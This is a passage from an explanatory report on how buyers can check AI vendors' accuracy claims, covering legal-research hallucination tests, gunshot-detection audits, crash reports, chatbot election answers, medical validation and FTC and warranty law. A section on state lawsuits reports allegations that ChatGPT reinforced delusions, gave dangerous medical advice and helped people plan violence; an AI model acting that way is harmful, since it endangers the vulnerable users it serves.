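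Thomson Reuters sold Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to law firms but did not generally give researchers access to it. The company refused three requests from the team, most of whom worked at Stanford University. The first results therefore covered Ask Practical Law AI, a narrower Thomson Reuters product that draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters gave the team access to AI-Assisted Research after those results came out.

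The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions the tools had already failed. They entered each one by hand and scored the answers themselves. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. A fourth scorer, who hadn't seen the original labels, scored 48 of the answers again and matched those labels on 85%.

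| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Among its complete answers, about 45% contained a hallucination, much the same as for Westlaw, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained one. Length could account for roughly half the gap between the two products.

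Only 22 of the 202 questions contained a false premise, and the tools were most accurate on those, so trick questions don't explain the results. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points either way for the 17% rate and 6 or 7 points for the 33% rate. Both rates are too high to be due to chance if the true rate is near zero.

LexisNexis promised that its *linked citations* were free of hallucinations, which may have been close to true if it meant that the links led to real cases. But a real case can contradict the tool's answer. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. LexisNexis made the limit clearer when it released a new version in 2024, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A lawyer would have learned very little from that promise about whether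 the answers were right.

The percentages describe products from the spring of 2024. Language models have improved so much since then that a firm choosing a tool today shouldn't use those percentages to estimate its performance. The firm should still ask whether a vendor's error rate counts mistakes anywhere in an answer or only citations to cases that don't exist.

### Gunshot alerts in New York

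The California company SoundThinking sells police forces ShotSpotter, a system that uses sensors to detect gunfire and alert officers to its location. According to Smart Cities Dive, New York's police department was expected to spend more than $54 million on it between 2014 and the end of 2024. The city's comptroller, who audits city departments, quoted the company's description of it as a "proven detection system" that is "faster and more accurate".

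The New York City Comptroller's office compared alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system used by the police, with what officers found when they arrived. Its *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) reported that only 13% of alerts identified confirmed shootings. The share was 20% in the best month the office examined. Yet its *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that ShotSpotter had met the performance targets in its contract.

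Both findings can be true because the targets focused on avoiding missed shootings. Suppose a city has 100 confirmed shootings and the system detects 90 of them. Its detection rate is 90% whether it sends 100 alerts or 700, but with 700 alerts, only about 13% match a confirmed shooting. A vendor could produce a more flattering figure by counting every alert as correct until a customer reports a mistake. Officers who find an empty street usually can't tell what made the noise, so they would have few mistakes to report.

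SoundThinking replied that the audit had focused on the wrong metrics, and it has a reasonable case. An unconfirmed alert may still be correct, since people can fire a gun, pick up the casings and leave before the police arrive. So the share of alerts caused by gunfire is probably higher than 13%, though nobody knows by how much. The comptroller's statement, quoted by Security Management, went too far in describing the problem as "chasing down car backfires and construction noise". Still, a city paying for officers' time needs to know how often they find something, and a detection rate doesn't measure that.

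In this case the customer, a police department, kept useful evidence from the public, as did the vendor. Brooklyn Defenders, an organisation of public defenders that is critical of the system, obtained a police dataset showing that the department had tracked the outcome of alerts since 2015. It says the department did not share this data with the public for nine years. A summary from the New York City Comptroller (2024) shows that the department disagreed with advice to carry out a more thorough evaluation before renewing the contract. The department neither accepted nor rejected a recommendation to set accuracy standards that took unconfirmed alerts into account.

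### Crash reports from Waymo and Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, requires makers of self-driving cars to report crashes, so they can't keep all their failures private. Each report includes a narrative of what happened, but a company can ask the agency to withhold it as confidential business information. When the motoring journalist Noah Washington compared Waymo and Tesla, Waymo had filed 697 reports with full narratives, while Tesla had filed 18, all with the narrative blacked out.

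Electrek reported in May 2026 that Tesla had removed the redactions from all 17 of its automated-driving narratives. For most of the previous year, according to Electrek, Tesla had been the only operator to redact its narratives completely. Washington's article is undated, so it is unclear whether the 18 reports were an earlier count or included a later redacted one.

Tesla has also sought confidentiality more widely. In June 2025 it told NHTSA that all its answers about the safety of its robotaxis in Texas were confidential, according to Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025). It later asked the agency to withhold marked material on 22 crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Tesla has argued that competitors could use such information to improve their technology and that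 "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. In a court case about driver-assistance systems, which a human driver must supervise, it also argued that owners expect their crash data to stay private, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

These arguments may justify withholding software details or an owner's identity. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a short account of who hit whom, since Waymo competes in the same market and has published hundreds of such accounts. Fear of bad publicity does not justify a regulator keeping safety information secret.

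When Tesla removed the redactions, however, Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, although a few were concerning. Assuming the worst about every hidden narrative would have been wrong. Tesla's silence was still a reason for caution, because nobody outside the company and the agency could have known what the narratives contained.

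Outsiders can't tell from the crash counts alone which company's cars are safer, because they also need to know how far each fleet drove. Waymo's 697 crashes would be a lower rate than Tesla's 18 over the same period only if Waymo's cars had driven more than about 39 times as far. Even with the mileage, 18 crashes are too few to give a precise rate. Tesla's expected number of crashes over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 28, so the two rates would be hard to tell apart if Waymo's cars had driven between about 25 and 65 times as far. A fair comparison would also require the two fleets to have driven on similar kinds of roads.

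The narratives help readers judge who was at fault, which the counts don't show, but the companies write them. Waymo's openness lets readers look for patterns and compare an account with a police report or video, though it doesn't by itself show that Waymo's cars are safe.

### Chatbots and voting rules

Vendors of general-purpose chatbots can't easily stop outsiders from testing them, but they can dispute whether the tests covered what people use, as happened just before the American elections of November 2026. A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services, using common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms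 Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

NPR, the American public radio network, reported the findings nationally in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of the work through its application programming interface (API). An API lets other software send requests to a model directly, without the instructions and tools that the company adds to its own app. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

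Anthropic's objection was legitimate in principle. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, changing the software around a model moved its score by 37 points, and a chatbot that can look up a county's election website should give better answers than one that can't. But "may have been inactive" is only a possible explanation. The nonprofit's reply is also hard to assess because it described the comparison as internal. Anthropic was well placed to settle the matter by putting the same questions to its public app. Two hundred questions through each route would almost certainly have been enough to distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in six.

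Anthropic also said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September. That figure is relevant to a separate NPR test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, but not to wrong answers about deadlines. Voting questions were also becoming more common. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put conversations about elections or voting at about 0.51% of the American total. The share was more than 5% on Election Day, when people asked about topics such as registering to vote, according to the company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

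Meta had made a stronger version of the same objection two years earlier, when its spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the results of another election test were "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror a person's usual experience with a chatbot. A difference in configuration rarely makes a result meaningless, because many businesses build products on the API. Their customers get whatever the API returns, so it may be the right thing to test for them. For anyone else, the result is provisional until somebody repeats the test on the consumer app.

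### How typical these cases are

Outsiders have more reason to test a product that users complain about, and failures make better news, so Epic's first model, the legal tools and Evolv's knife results may exaggerate how often products fall far short of vendors' figures. Suppose one product in five falls far short of its claims, and outsiders publish tests of half of those but only one in twenty of the others. Out of 1,000 products, they would publish tests of 100 failures and 40 successes, which is a failure rate of 71% when the true rate is 20%.

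Favourable results do get published. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which NPR ran nine weeks before its election story, reported that chatbots mostly debunked the propaganda and did better than search engines. The States United Democracy Center tested AI platforms on election questions and found the answers technically accurate but incomplete. The results for Epic's second model and Epoch AI's checks of published science scores also favoured the vendors. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from a handful of cases that came to public attention for different reasons.

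Systematic reviews of medical AI are a better guide, because reviewers search for every study that meets set criteria. The relevant comparison is between internal validation, which tests a model on held-back cases from the developer's own data, and external validation, which uses data from elsewhere. *Radiology artificial intelligence* found 77 studies of medical imaging that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by an average of 6% in external validation. Results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Another review, cited in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, found that most models did worse on external data and that almost a quarter lost more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

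By these standards, the first Epic model was among the worst quarter or so of models, because its AUC at Michigan was 0.13 to 0.20 below the range on the fact sheet. Its replacement showed no clear drop, which is better than average.

Averages can hide wide variation. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, models caught 92% of lupus cases in studies that used only internal validation and 90% in those with external validation. But the review's prediction interval, the range in which a new external study's result would probably fall, ran from 32% to 99%. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, and a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal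 melanoma*, a review of AI for an eye cancer, all three externally tested models did about as well as before or better.

The reviews also have a selection problem. In both the radiology review and the lupus review, only 31% of the studies included external validation. Researchers whose model failed at another hospital may also have been less keen to publish, so the true average drop could be larger than 6%. But half of the radiology studies used data from 460 patients or fewer, and the drop may be smaller for a commercial product trained on far more patients. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

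### How large a discount the evidence supports

If only the developer has tested a medical model, and on data like that used to build it, a hospital should expect performance to be about 6% lower than advertised and allow for a much larger drop. An advertised AUC of 0.90 would become about 0.85, with a chance of one in four or five of being around 0.80 or lower. The same percentage drop matters more when the advertised accuracy is high. A 6% drop from 95% leaves about 89%, which more than doubles the number of errors.

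If a product performing at the low end of that range could harm patients, a larger discount is a poor substitute for a local test. A hospital can run the model without anyone acting on its scores until 100 patients have developed the condition, which is enough to measure a detection rate of 60% to within about 10 points. This needn't take long for a common condition. The Michigan hospital in the 2026 study recorded 1,345 usable sepsis cases in four months, so it would have reached 100 in about nine days.

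The evidence doesn't support automatically discounting a vendor's figure when outsiders have tested the current version at several places like the buyer's and broadly confirmed that figure. A hospital that resembles the four in the 2026 study and is prepared to tune the model as they did can treat Epic's AUC for the second version as roughly accurate. It still has to use its own base rate to work out how many false alarms to expect. The confirmation doesn't apply to other versions, including Epic's original model, which some hospitals still use.

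Buyers can't correct an advertised figure by discounting it if it measures the wrong thing. A lawyer who subtracted 6% from "100% hallucination-free" would expect 94% of answers to be accurate, but the researchers found that only 65% of Lexis+ AI's answers were. A police force would make the same mistake if it lowered a detection rate slightly and treated the result as the share of alerts that are real. Buyers in these markets should set the advertised number aside until the vendor has said what it counted, and then ask for the number they need. The medical reviews offer little help in estimating that number, because they compare the same measure in two places and include no legal tools, gunshot detectors or cars.

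## Law that requires advertisers to hold evidence

A buyer who never tested a product, and whose contract includes no promise about errors, still has some legal protection. In the United States, a vendor must have evidence for a reliability figure, which lawyers call substantiation, before advertising it. Vendors don't have to publish this evidence, so the requirement protects buyers only if vendors expect somebody to check.

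### A claim can be unlawful even if it is true

The FTC enforces this duty under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement attached to its Thompson Medical decision, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. A vendor that makes an objective claim without a reasonable basis therefore misleads buyers about its evidence, even if the claim is true.

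Suppose a vendor advertises 95% accuracy without running any tests, and a customer later measures 96%. The customer got what the vendor promised, but the vendor still broke the law when it published the figure without evidence.

The FTC considers six factors when deciding how much evidence is reasonable. For an advertised error rate in AI-written hospital summaries, some of these factors are reasons to require more evidence and others are reasons to require less.

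| Factor | How it might apply to hospital summaries |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | An exact rate calls for a measurement |
| Product | Software used in patient care needs more evidence than a tool for writing slogans |
| Consequences of a false claim | Doctors might trust a summary that leaves out an allergy |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | Hospitals could choose safer software |
| Cost of developing the evidence | Proving a rate of one in 100,000 could take 50,000 hours of expert time |
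| Amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable | Experts have no common definition of a severe error |

A small vendor may not be able to afford 50,000 hours of review. That is a good reason to advertise a more modest rate, but it doesn't justify advertising one in 100,000 without the evidence.

The rule is stricter for advertisers that mention their evidence, because they must have at least as much as they mention. A vendor that writes "independent tests prove" needs independent tests. The same applies when an advertisement only implies a certain kind of evidence. A figure such as 98.3% probably implies that the vendor measured something, since few readers would expect a decimal place otherwise.

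Tests that a vendor runs after publishing a claim can't replace the ones it should have run before. The FTC may still consider them when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, or how broad an order should be. It says that suing is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true. The FTC would therefore probably not sue the vendor in the example, even though the vendor broke the law.

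The FTC normally asks companies for their evidence in private, by letter or by a formal demand. It once made public requests to whole industries, but concluded that these cost a lot and achieved little more than individual ones. Through a private request, an FTC lawyer can read a test report that a hospital may see only under an NDA and a reporter can't see at all. But the public rarely learns of an investigation before it ends. Buyers shouldn't treat the absence of a case as approval, because the FTC may never have asked for the evidence.

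### False claims, unsupported claims and vague praise

The FTC can challenge a claim as false, unsupported, or both. To show that a claim is false, it needs evidence from any time of how the product performs. It can show that a claim is unsupported just by examining the evidence the vendor had when it published the claim. This helps considerably when the model is secret, because the FTC can win without testing it. But a buyer learns less from a finding that a claim was unsupported, since the product may be good but not properly tested.

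Vague praise such as "Smarter notes for busy doctors", which lawyers call puffery, needs no evidence because sensible buyers don't take it as fact. TORTUS's description of itself as the "safest" supplier is harder to classify. Some buyers would read it as boasting, but others might assume that somebody had compared the suppliers, and an American advertiser would need evidence if that reading were reasonable. Vendors can avoid the rule by replacing figures with praise, so when a figure disappears from a vendor's website, a buyer should ask why.

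### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, offered a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024.

The FTC's *Complaint* describes the tool differently. Workado hadn't built, trained or adjusted the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put "academic" in its name. Workado promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from AI models that the students hadn't used in training. Workado didn't test it on such text and relied on the result the students got on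 academic writing.

The students had also tested the model on other writing, and published those results too.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text, human and AI-written | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught | 53.2% |

On the kind of text Workado's customers usually submitted, the error rate was therefore at least 25.5%, 15 times the 1.7% the company's advertising implied.

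The FTC's press release confused two of these measurements. It gave the product's accuracy on general text as 53% and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is a detection rate, the share of AI-written text that the product flagged, and a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If the students' test contained equal amounts of human and AI text, and both figures came from the same run, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human writing, and about 93% of the texts it flagged were AI-written. The FTC's comparison is fair for marketers who wanted to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy, which is how the complaint uses it, but unfair as a description of the whole product.

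Even so, the FTC had a strong case. Anyone who knew which model Workado used could have found the lower figures online, and Workado was in the best position to know.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado may not claim that its AI detectors work unless it holds competent and reliable evidence each time it makes the claim. It must also keep its test records, file compliance reports and email its customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years. The evidence must be recent enough to support the claim, so a new generation of language models may call for new tests, but a new advertisement doesn't necessarily require them. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* goes a little too far in interpreting the order as requiring new tests every time the company repeats a claim.

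Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). A full-year subscription would have cost a customer nearly $600, and the order entitled that customer to an email but not a refund.

### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, a California company, sells face recognition software for home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC announced a case over four of the company's claims, which show that the same advertising can contain both false and unsupported claims.

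| IntelliVision's claim | FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | False or misleading |
| Zero gender or racial bias | No evidence to support it |
| Training on millions of faces | Training on about 100,000 people, plus altered versions of their images |
| A photo or video can't fool the system | Inadequate evidence |

The first claim seems to be more than puffery, because buyers can rank products by accuracy if somebody has tested them. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that results from a US government testing programme undermined the company's claims.

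No test could have supported IntelliVision's claim of zero bias, because a test can only put an upper limit on the difference between groups. IntelliVision could have published the error rate for each group and the number of people tested, which would have been more useful to buyers and easier to defend.

The FTC finalised its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. The company may no longer make claims about the accuracy or lack of bias of its face recognition without competent and reliable testing. The order covers accuracy and bias separately, so a good overall accuracy score would not entitle the company to say that its software works equally well for everyone.

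### Cox Media Group and a service that didn't exist

Many buyers of AI are businesses, and American advertising law protects them too. The FTC's 2026 case against Cox Media Group, which runs radio and television stations, concerned Active Listening, a marketing service that Cox sold to small businesses. Cox said that AI analysed conversations picked up by phones, televisions and smart speakers to find people who were about to buy something.

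According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Cox, the service didn't use voice data, and Cox was reselling data brokers' email lists for much more than it paid. Cox also promised customers within 10 or 20 miles, but the lists covered the whole country. The FTC charged that these claims were false or misleading, so it didn't need to argue about whether Cox had enough evidence for them.

The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and that two marketing firms involved in the service, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, would pay $25,000 each. The money is meant to partly refund customers. Cox didn't admit wrongdoing, and said its local marketing team had relied on materials from an outside vendor.

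That explanation is a useful warning about resold AI products. Cox sold MindSift's service under its own name, much as Workado sold the students' model, and both repeated claims about technology they had not developed. A buyer should ask who developed the system and whether the seller has tested it, because a familiar company's name on the product may add no evidence for the claim.

### What counts as competent and reliable evidence for AI

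The Workado order defines competent and reliable evidence as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively. Experts in the field must generally accept that the methods give accurate results. When appropriate, the evidence must be scientific.

The order's list of records is more specific than this general definition. Workado must keep any of the following records that it has, and each could expose a different way of producing a misleading figure.

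| Records Workado must keep | Problem they could reveal |
|---|---|
| Test plans, changes to them and reasons for the chosen metrics | The company changed what counts as an error after seeing the results |
| Sources of the test data and the share in each category | Half of the test cases are positive, but only 2% of customers' cases are |
| Steps taken to keep training data out of the test | The model had already seen the questions |
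| Reasons why the test data suit the expected use | The company tested academic abstracts but sells to marketers |
| Statistical analyses, including preliminary ones | The company published the best of several results |
| Tests and complaints that cast doubt on the claim | The company ignored unfavourable evidence |

The statistical analyses include confusion matrices, tables that count correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections separately. A confusion matrix would have prevented the mix-up over Workado's 53%.

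The order doesn't set a minimum sample size or require an independent tester. It also leaves much to professional opinion, which works better in some fields than others. Experts have long-established methods for testing face recognition, but they don't yet agree on what to count when testing hospital summaries. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect the standards for AI claims to keep developing and to require information about both training and testing.

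The list binds only Workado, but any buyer can ask a vendor for the same records. A company that has tested its product properly should already have most of them.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC published a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. The FTC is concerned about companies that deliberately distort a model's answers for ideological reasons without telling users. Despite its title, the statement has little to do with advertised accuracy figures.

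Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's argument that AI companies lead people to expect answers as accurate and objective as the technology allows, so a company that secretly designs its model to pursue some other aim may be deceiving them. The FTC says that ordinary hallucinations generally don't raise the same concern, and that a company can reduce its risk by disclosing the other aim prominently. It also argues that federal law may override state laws that push companies to pursue such aims, citing Colorado's AI law as an example.

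Critics with quite different politics oppose the proposal. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that the US Constitution protects a developer's choices about a model's answers as it protects a newspaper's editing. He also points out that the FTC identified no false advertisement, whereas it had a specific one in the Workado case. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), shares the agency's worry about conflicting state laws but opposes federal policing of what AI systems say. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government judging what is true.

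Other critics, including NCLC in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, dispute the premise that reducing a system's bias makes it less accurate. Beaudet, writing for an industry group, gives the example of face recognition, which developers have to adjust so that it works on both black and white faces. This is a good objection to any broad version of the proposal. IntelliVision got into trouble for claiming equal performance without proof, and a company that did the work to achieve it shouldn't have to worry that the work itself counts as deceptive. The FTC could answer that it targets only undisclosed aims that conflict with accuracy, but the final wording would need to make that clear.

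Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the proposal came almost four months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order, by which time Colorado had replaced its law. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August. The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version won't help a hospital decide whether to believe an advertised error rate.

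### State lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, as Texas did against Pieces. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued it in their own state's courts on 14 October.

Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks to children and other users, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state is seeking damages, refunds and civil penalties, among other remedies. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that the company "actively downplayed" dangerous errors. The other eight states similarly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced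 delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and break reminders, and that many competitors lacked them. It conceded that no system can be perfect, promised more safeguards, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

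These are only allegations, and they are harder to assess than the one against Workado. Nobody can compare "safe" with a measured rate until they know what OpenAI's users took it to mean. A few terrible conversations wouldn't establish that ChatGPT is usually dangerous, because such a widely used product would produce many of them even at a very low failure rate. But a company can mislead people about safety without giving a false number, for instance by not mentioning a serious risk it knows about. OpenAI's reply describes its protections but gives no evidence of how well they work. If the lawsuits proceed, the states can demand internal test results and messages, which could show what the company knew when it made its safety claims.

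### How the United Kingdom and Australia demand proof

The United Kingdom's advertising code has a similar rule. Before publishing a claim that people are likely to regard as objective, an advertiser must hold documentary evidence to prove it. The code also covers advertising to businesses. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded regulator, can ask for the evidence and may treat the claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate.

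The ASA publishes its formal rulings, which usually explain what evidence the advertiser supplied and why it was or wasn't good enough. It can keep genuinely secret material confidential. This is a good compromise for AI claims, because a reader can learn that a vendor tested 200 cases without seeing the cases themselves. The ASA's weakness is that it can't impose fines, though it can tell an advertiser to withdraw a claim and refer one that refuses to a regulator with legal powers.

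Australia has no general ban on unsupported claims, but the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can send a business a substantiation notice, which normally gives it 21 days to provide material that could support a claim. The business doesn't have to prove that the claim is true, but it can face penalties for ignoring the notice. To act against the claim itself, the regulator must usually show that it was misleading. Predictions are an exception, because they count as misleading if the business had no reasonable grounds for them. That exception would probably cover a statement like Pieces' claim that it was "on track" for less than one severe error in a million summaries.

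A notice gets evidence to a regulator quickly, but it helps a buyer only if the regulator then acts or publishes its findings. For a buyer deciding whether to believe a vendor, a published British ruling is more useful than a private request from either of the other two regulators.

### How much a buyer can infer from the rule

The rule arguably makes claims credible, because a vendor that publishes an accuracy figure without evidence is breaking the law, and most companies want to avoid that. The FTC official who criticised Workado also argued that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI companies to reach customers. If the law removed enough of those claims, buyers could trust the remaining ones more.

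How much buyers should trust an advertised claim depends on how many bad vendors the law deters. In the earlier example, a vendor that advertised high accuracy had only a 31% chance of being good, because 90% of bad vendors advertised it too. If the law led a fifth of those bad vendors to drop the claim, that chance would rise to 36%. If half of them dropped it, the chance would rise to 47.5%. The increase would be smaller if good vendors who hadn't tested their products dropped the claim too.

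Enforcement is probably too rare to deter anywhere near half of the vendors that would otherwise advertise unsupported figures. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the FTC announced or finalised cases over AI performance claims against DoNotPay (which advertised a "robot lawyer"), Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and Cox, among others. Even if there were several times as many cases, the total would be small compared with the number of companies selling AI. If the FTC catches one in 200 of the vendors that advertise unsupported figures, a vendor with $200,000 to gain would make more by being honest only if getting caught would cost it more than $40 million. That is far more than the $880,000 that Cox, a large company, paid.

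The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Workado and IntelliVision therefore risked fines only if they broke their orders, up to $53,088 per violation for Workado and $51,744 for IntelliVision. A company already under an order has more to lose from an unsupported claim than a competitor with a clean record, so its new accuracy figures may deserve slightly more trust from buyers on the subjects the order covers.

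Cases also come too late to warn many buyers. The FTC says Workado made its accuracy claims from November 2022 to June 2024, and the agency announced its case ten months after they stopped. Cox's sales presentations ended in mid-2024, nearly two years before the FTC announced its settlements.

Other lawsuits add to the deterrent, because states can often seek penalties for a first offence and investors can sue if false claims affect a company's share price, as Evolv's investors did. These risks are greatest for large, well-known vendors whose products the public uses, and much smaller for a private company that quotes an error rate in a sales meeting with one hospital, where a regulator is unlikely to hear it.

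Most of these cases settle without an admission of wrongdoing, so a buyer should look at the evidence behind the allegations. The case against Workado is convincing because the figures came from results published by the people who built its model. A complaint that only called a figure unsupported would be a reason to ask for the tests, but it wouldn't show that the product was poor.

The rule is most useful to buyers as a reason to ask for evidence. An American vendor that advertises a figure for its product's quality can't claim it never measured that quality without admitting that it may have broken the law. A vendor that has advertised no figure can plausibly give that excuse. A buyer can ask to see the evidence the vendor held when it first published the figure, and offer to sign an NDA. Suppose the buyer starts with a 30% chance that the vendor is good, and that 80% of good vendors and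 30% of bad ones would agree to the request. The chance that the vendor is good then rises to 53% if it agrees and falls to 11% if it refuses.

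## Putting the claim into the contract

A vendor can show a buyer good evidence for an accuracy figure and still owe nothing if the product performs worse. The buyer has a claim only if the figure became a warranty, a contractual promise about the product that gives the buyer a remedy if the vendor breaks it. A figure in a sales presentation can become a warranty even if the vendor didn't intend it to, but a few standard paragraphs in the vendor's contract can cancel that warranty.

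### When a sales claim becomes a warranty

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law whose rules on selling goods apply in nearly every American state. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, that state's version of the warranty rule, lists three things that can create an express warranty: a statement of fact or promise about the goods, a description of them, and a sample or model. Each must be "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warrant", so "catches 98% of fraudulent invoices" can create a warranty. Opinion and praise, such as "the smartest invoice checker you can buy", don't create one.

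Buyers don't have to prove that they relied on the statement. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, which combines the drafters' explanations with notes on Hawaii cases, courts presume that what a seller says during negotiations is part of the bargain unless the seller proves otherwise. In one case, a seller was in breach for delivering a crane with 24-inch treads after describing it as having 30-inch treads. But advertisements didn't create a warranty when nothing showed that the buyer had seen them. A buyer who cares about a figure on a vendor's website should therefore quote it in an email and ask the vendor to confirm it.

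A demonstration may also create a warranty, though less reliably. The drafters treat a sample taken from the actual stock as a stronger promise than a model of something not yet on hand. By analogy, a vendor that demonstrates the version it will deliver has probably promised more than one that demonstrates a prototype.

### How the written contract cancels it

Many contracts disclaim "all warranties, express or implied", but under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316*, a disclaimer has no effect where a court can't reasonably reconcile it with an express warranty. So if the contract itself promises 98%, a general disclaimer further down shouldn't by itself remove the promise.

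The entire-agreement clause, which makes the written contract the whole deal, is usually the more dangerous paragraph for buyers. Courts may then apply the parol evidence rule, which excludes earlier statements that would add to or contradict a complete written agreement. The *Sales and Leases Outline* explains that once the rule excludes the statement that created the warranty, the disclaimer prevails. The 98% in the sales presentation is then no longer a warranty, although a buyer who can prove that the vendor lied may still have a claim for fraud.

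A liability cap works differently. It leaves the promise in place but limits what the vendor pays for breaking it.

Vendors often promise much less in their standard terms than in their marketing. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but it has supplied its online services "as is" under its general terms for American customers. OpenAI publishes hallucination rates for its models, but under its December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, it also supplied the service "as is", with no warranty of accuracy. Those terms capped liability at the greater of $100 or the previous year's fees, so somebody paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Vendors revise their terms often, and large customers negotiate their own, so a buyer has to read the version attached to the order.

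### Software that the buyer never receives

The UCC's sales rules cover goods, but most AI products run on the vendor's computers. Courts usually ask whether a mixed contract is mainly for goods or for services. Gottlieb (2015) notes in *Installation Failure* that the US Supreme Court has never decided whether software is a good or a service.

In *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc*, which a federal court in Wisconsin decided in 2022, Marquette sued over a failed application for a federal grant. It had used Kuali's online software to apply, and a bug counted some entries twice, which pushed the budget over the $3.75 million limit. Marquette sought nearly $4.5 million, about 120 times the roughly $37,000 it paid Kuali each year.

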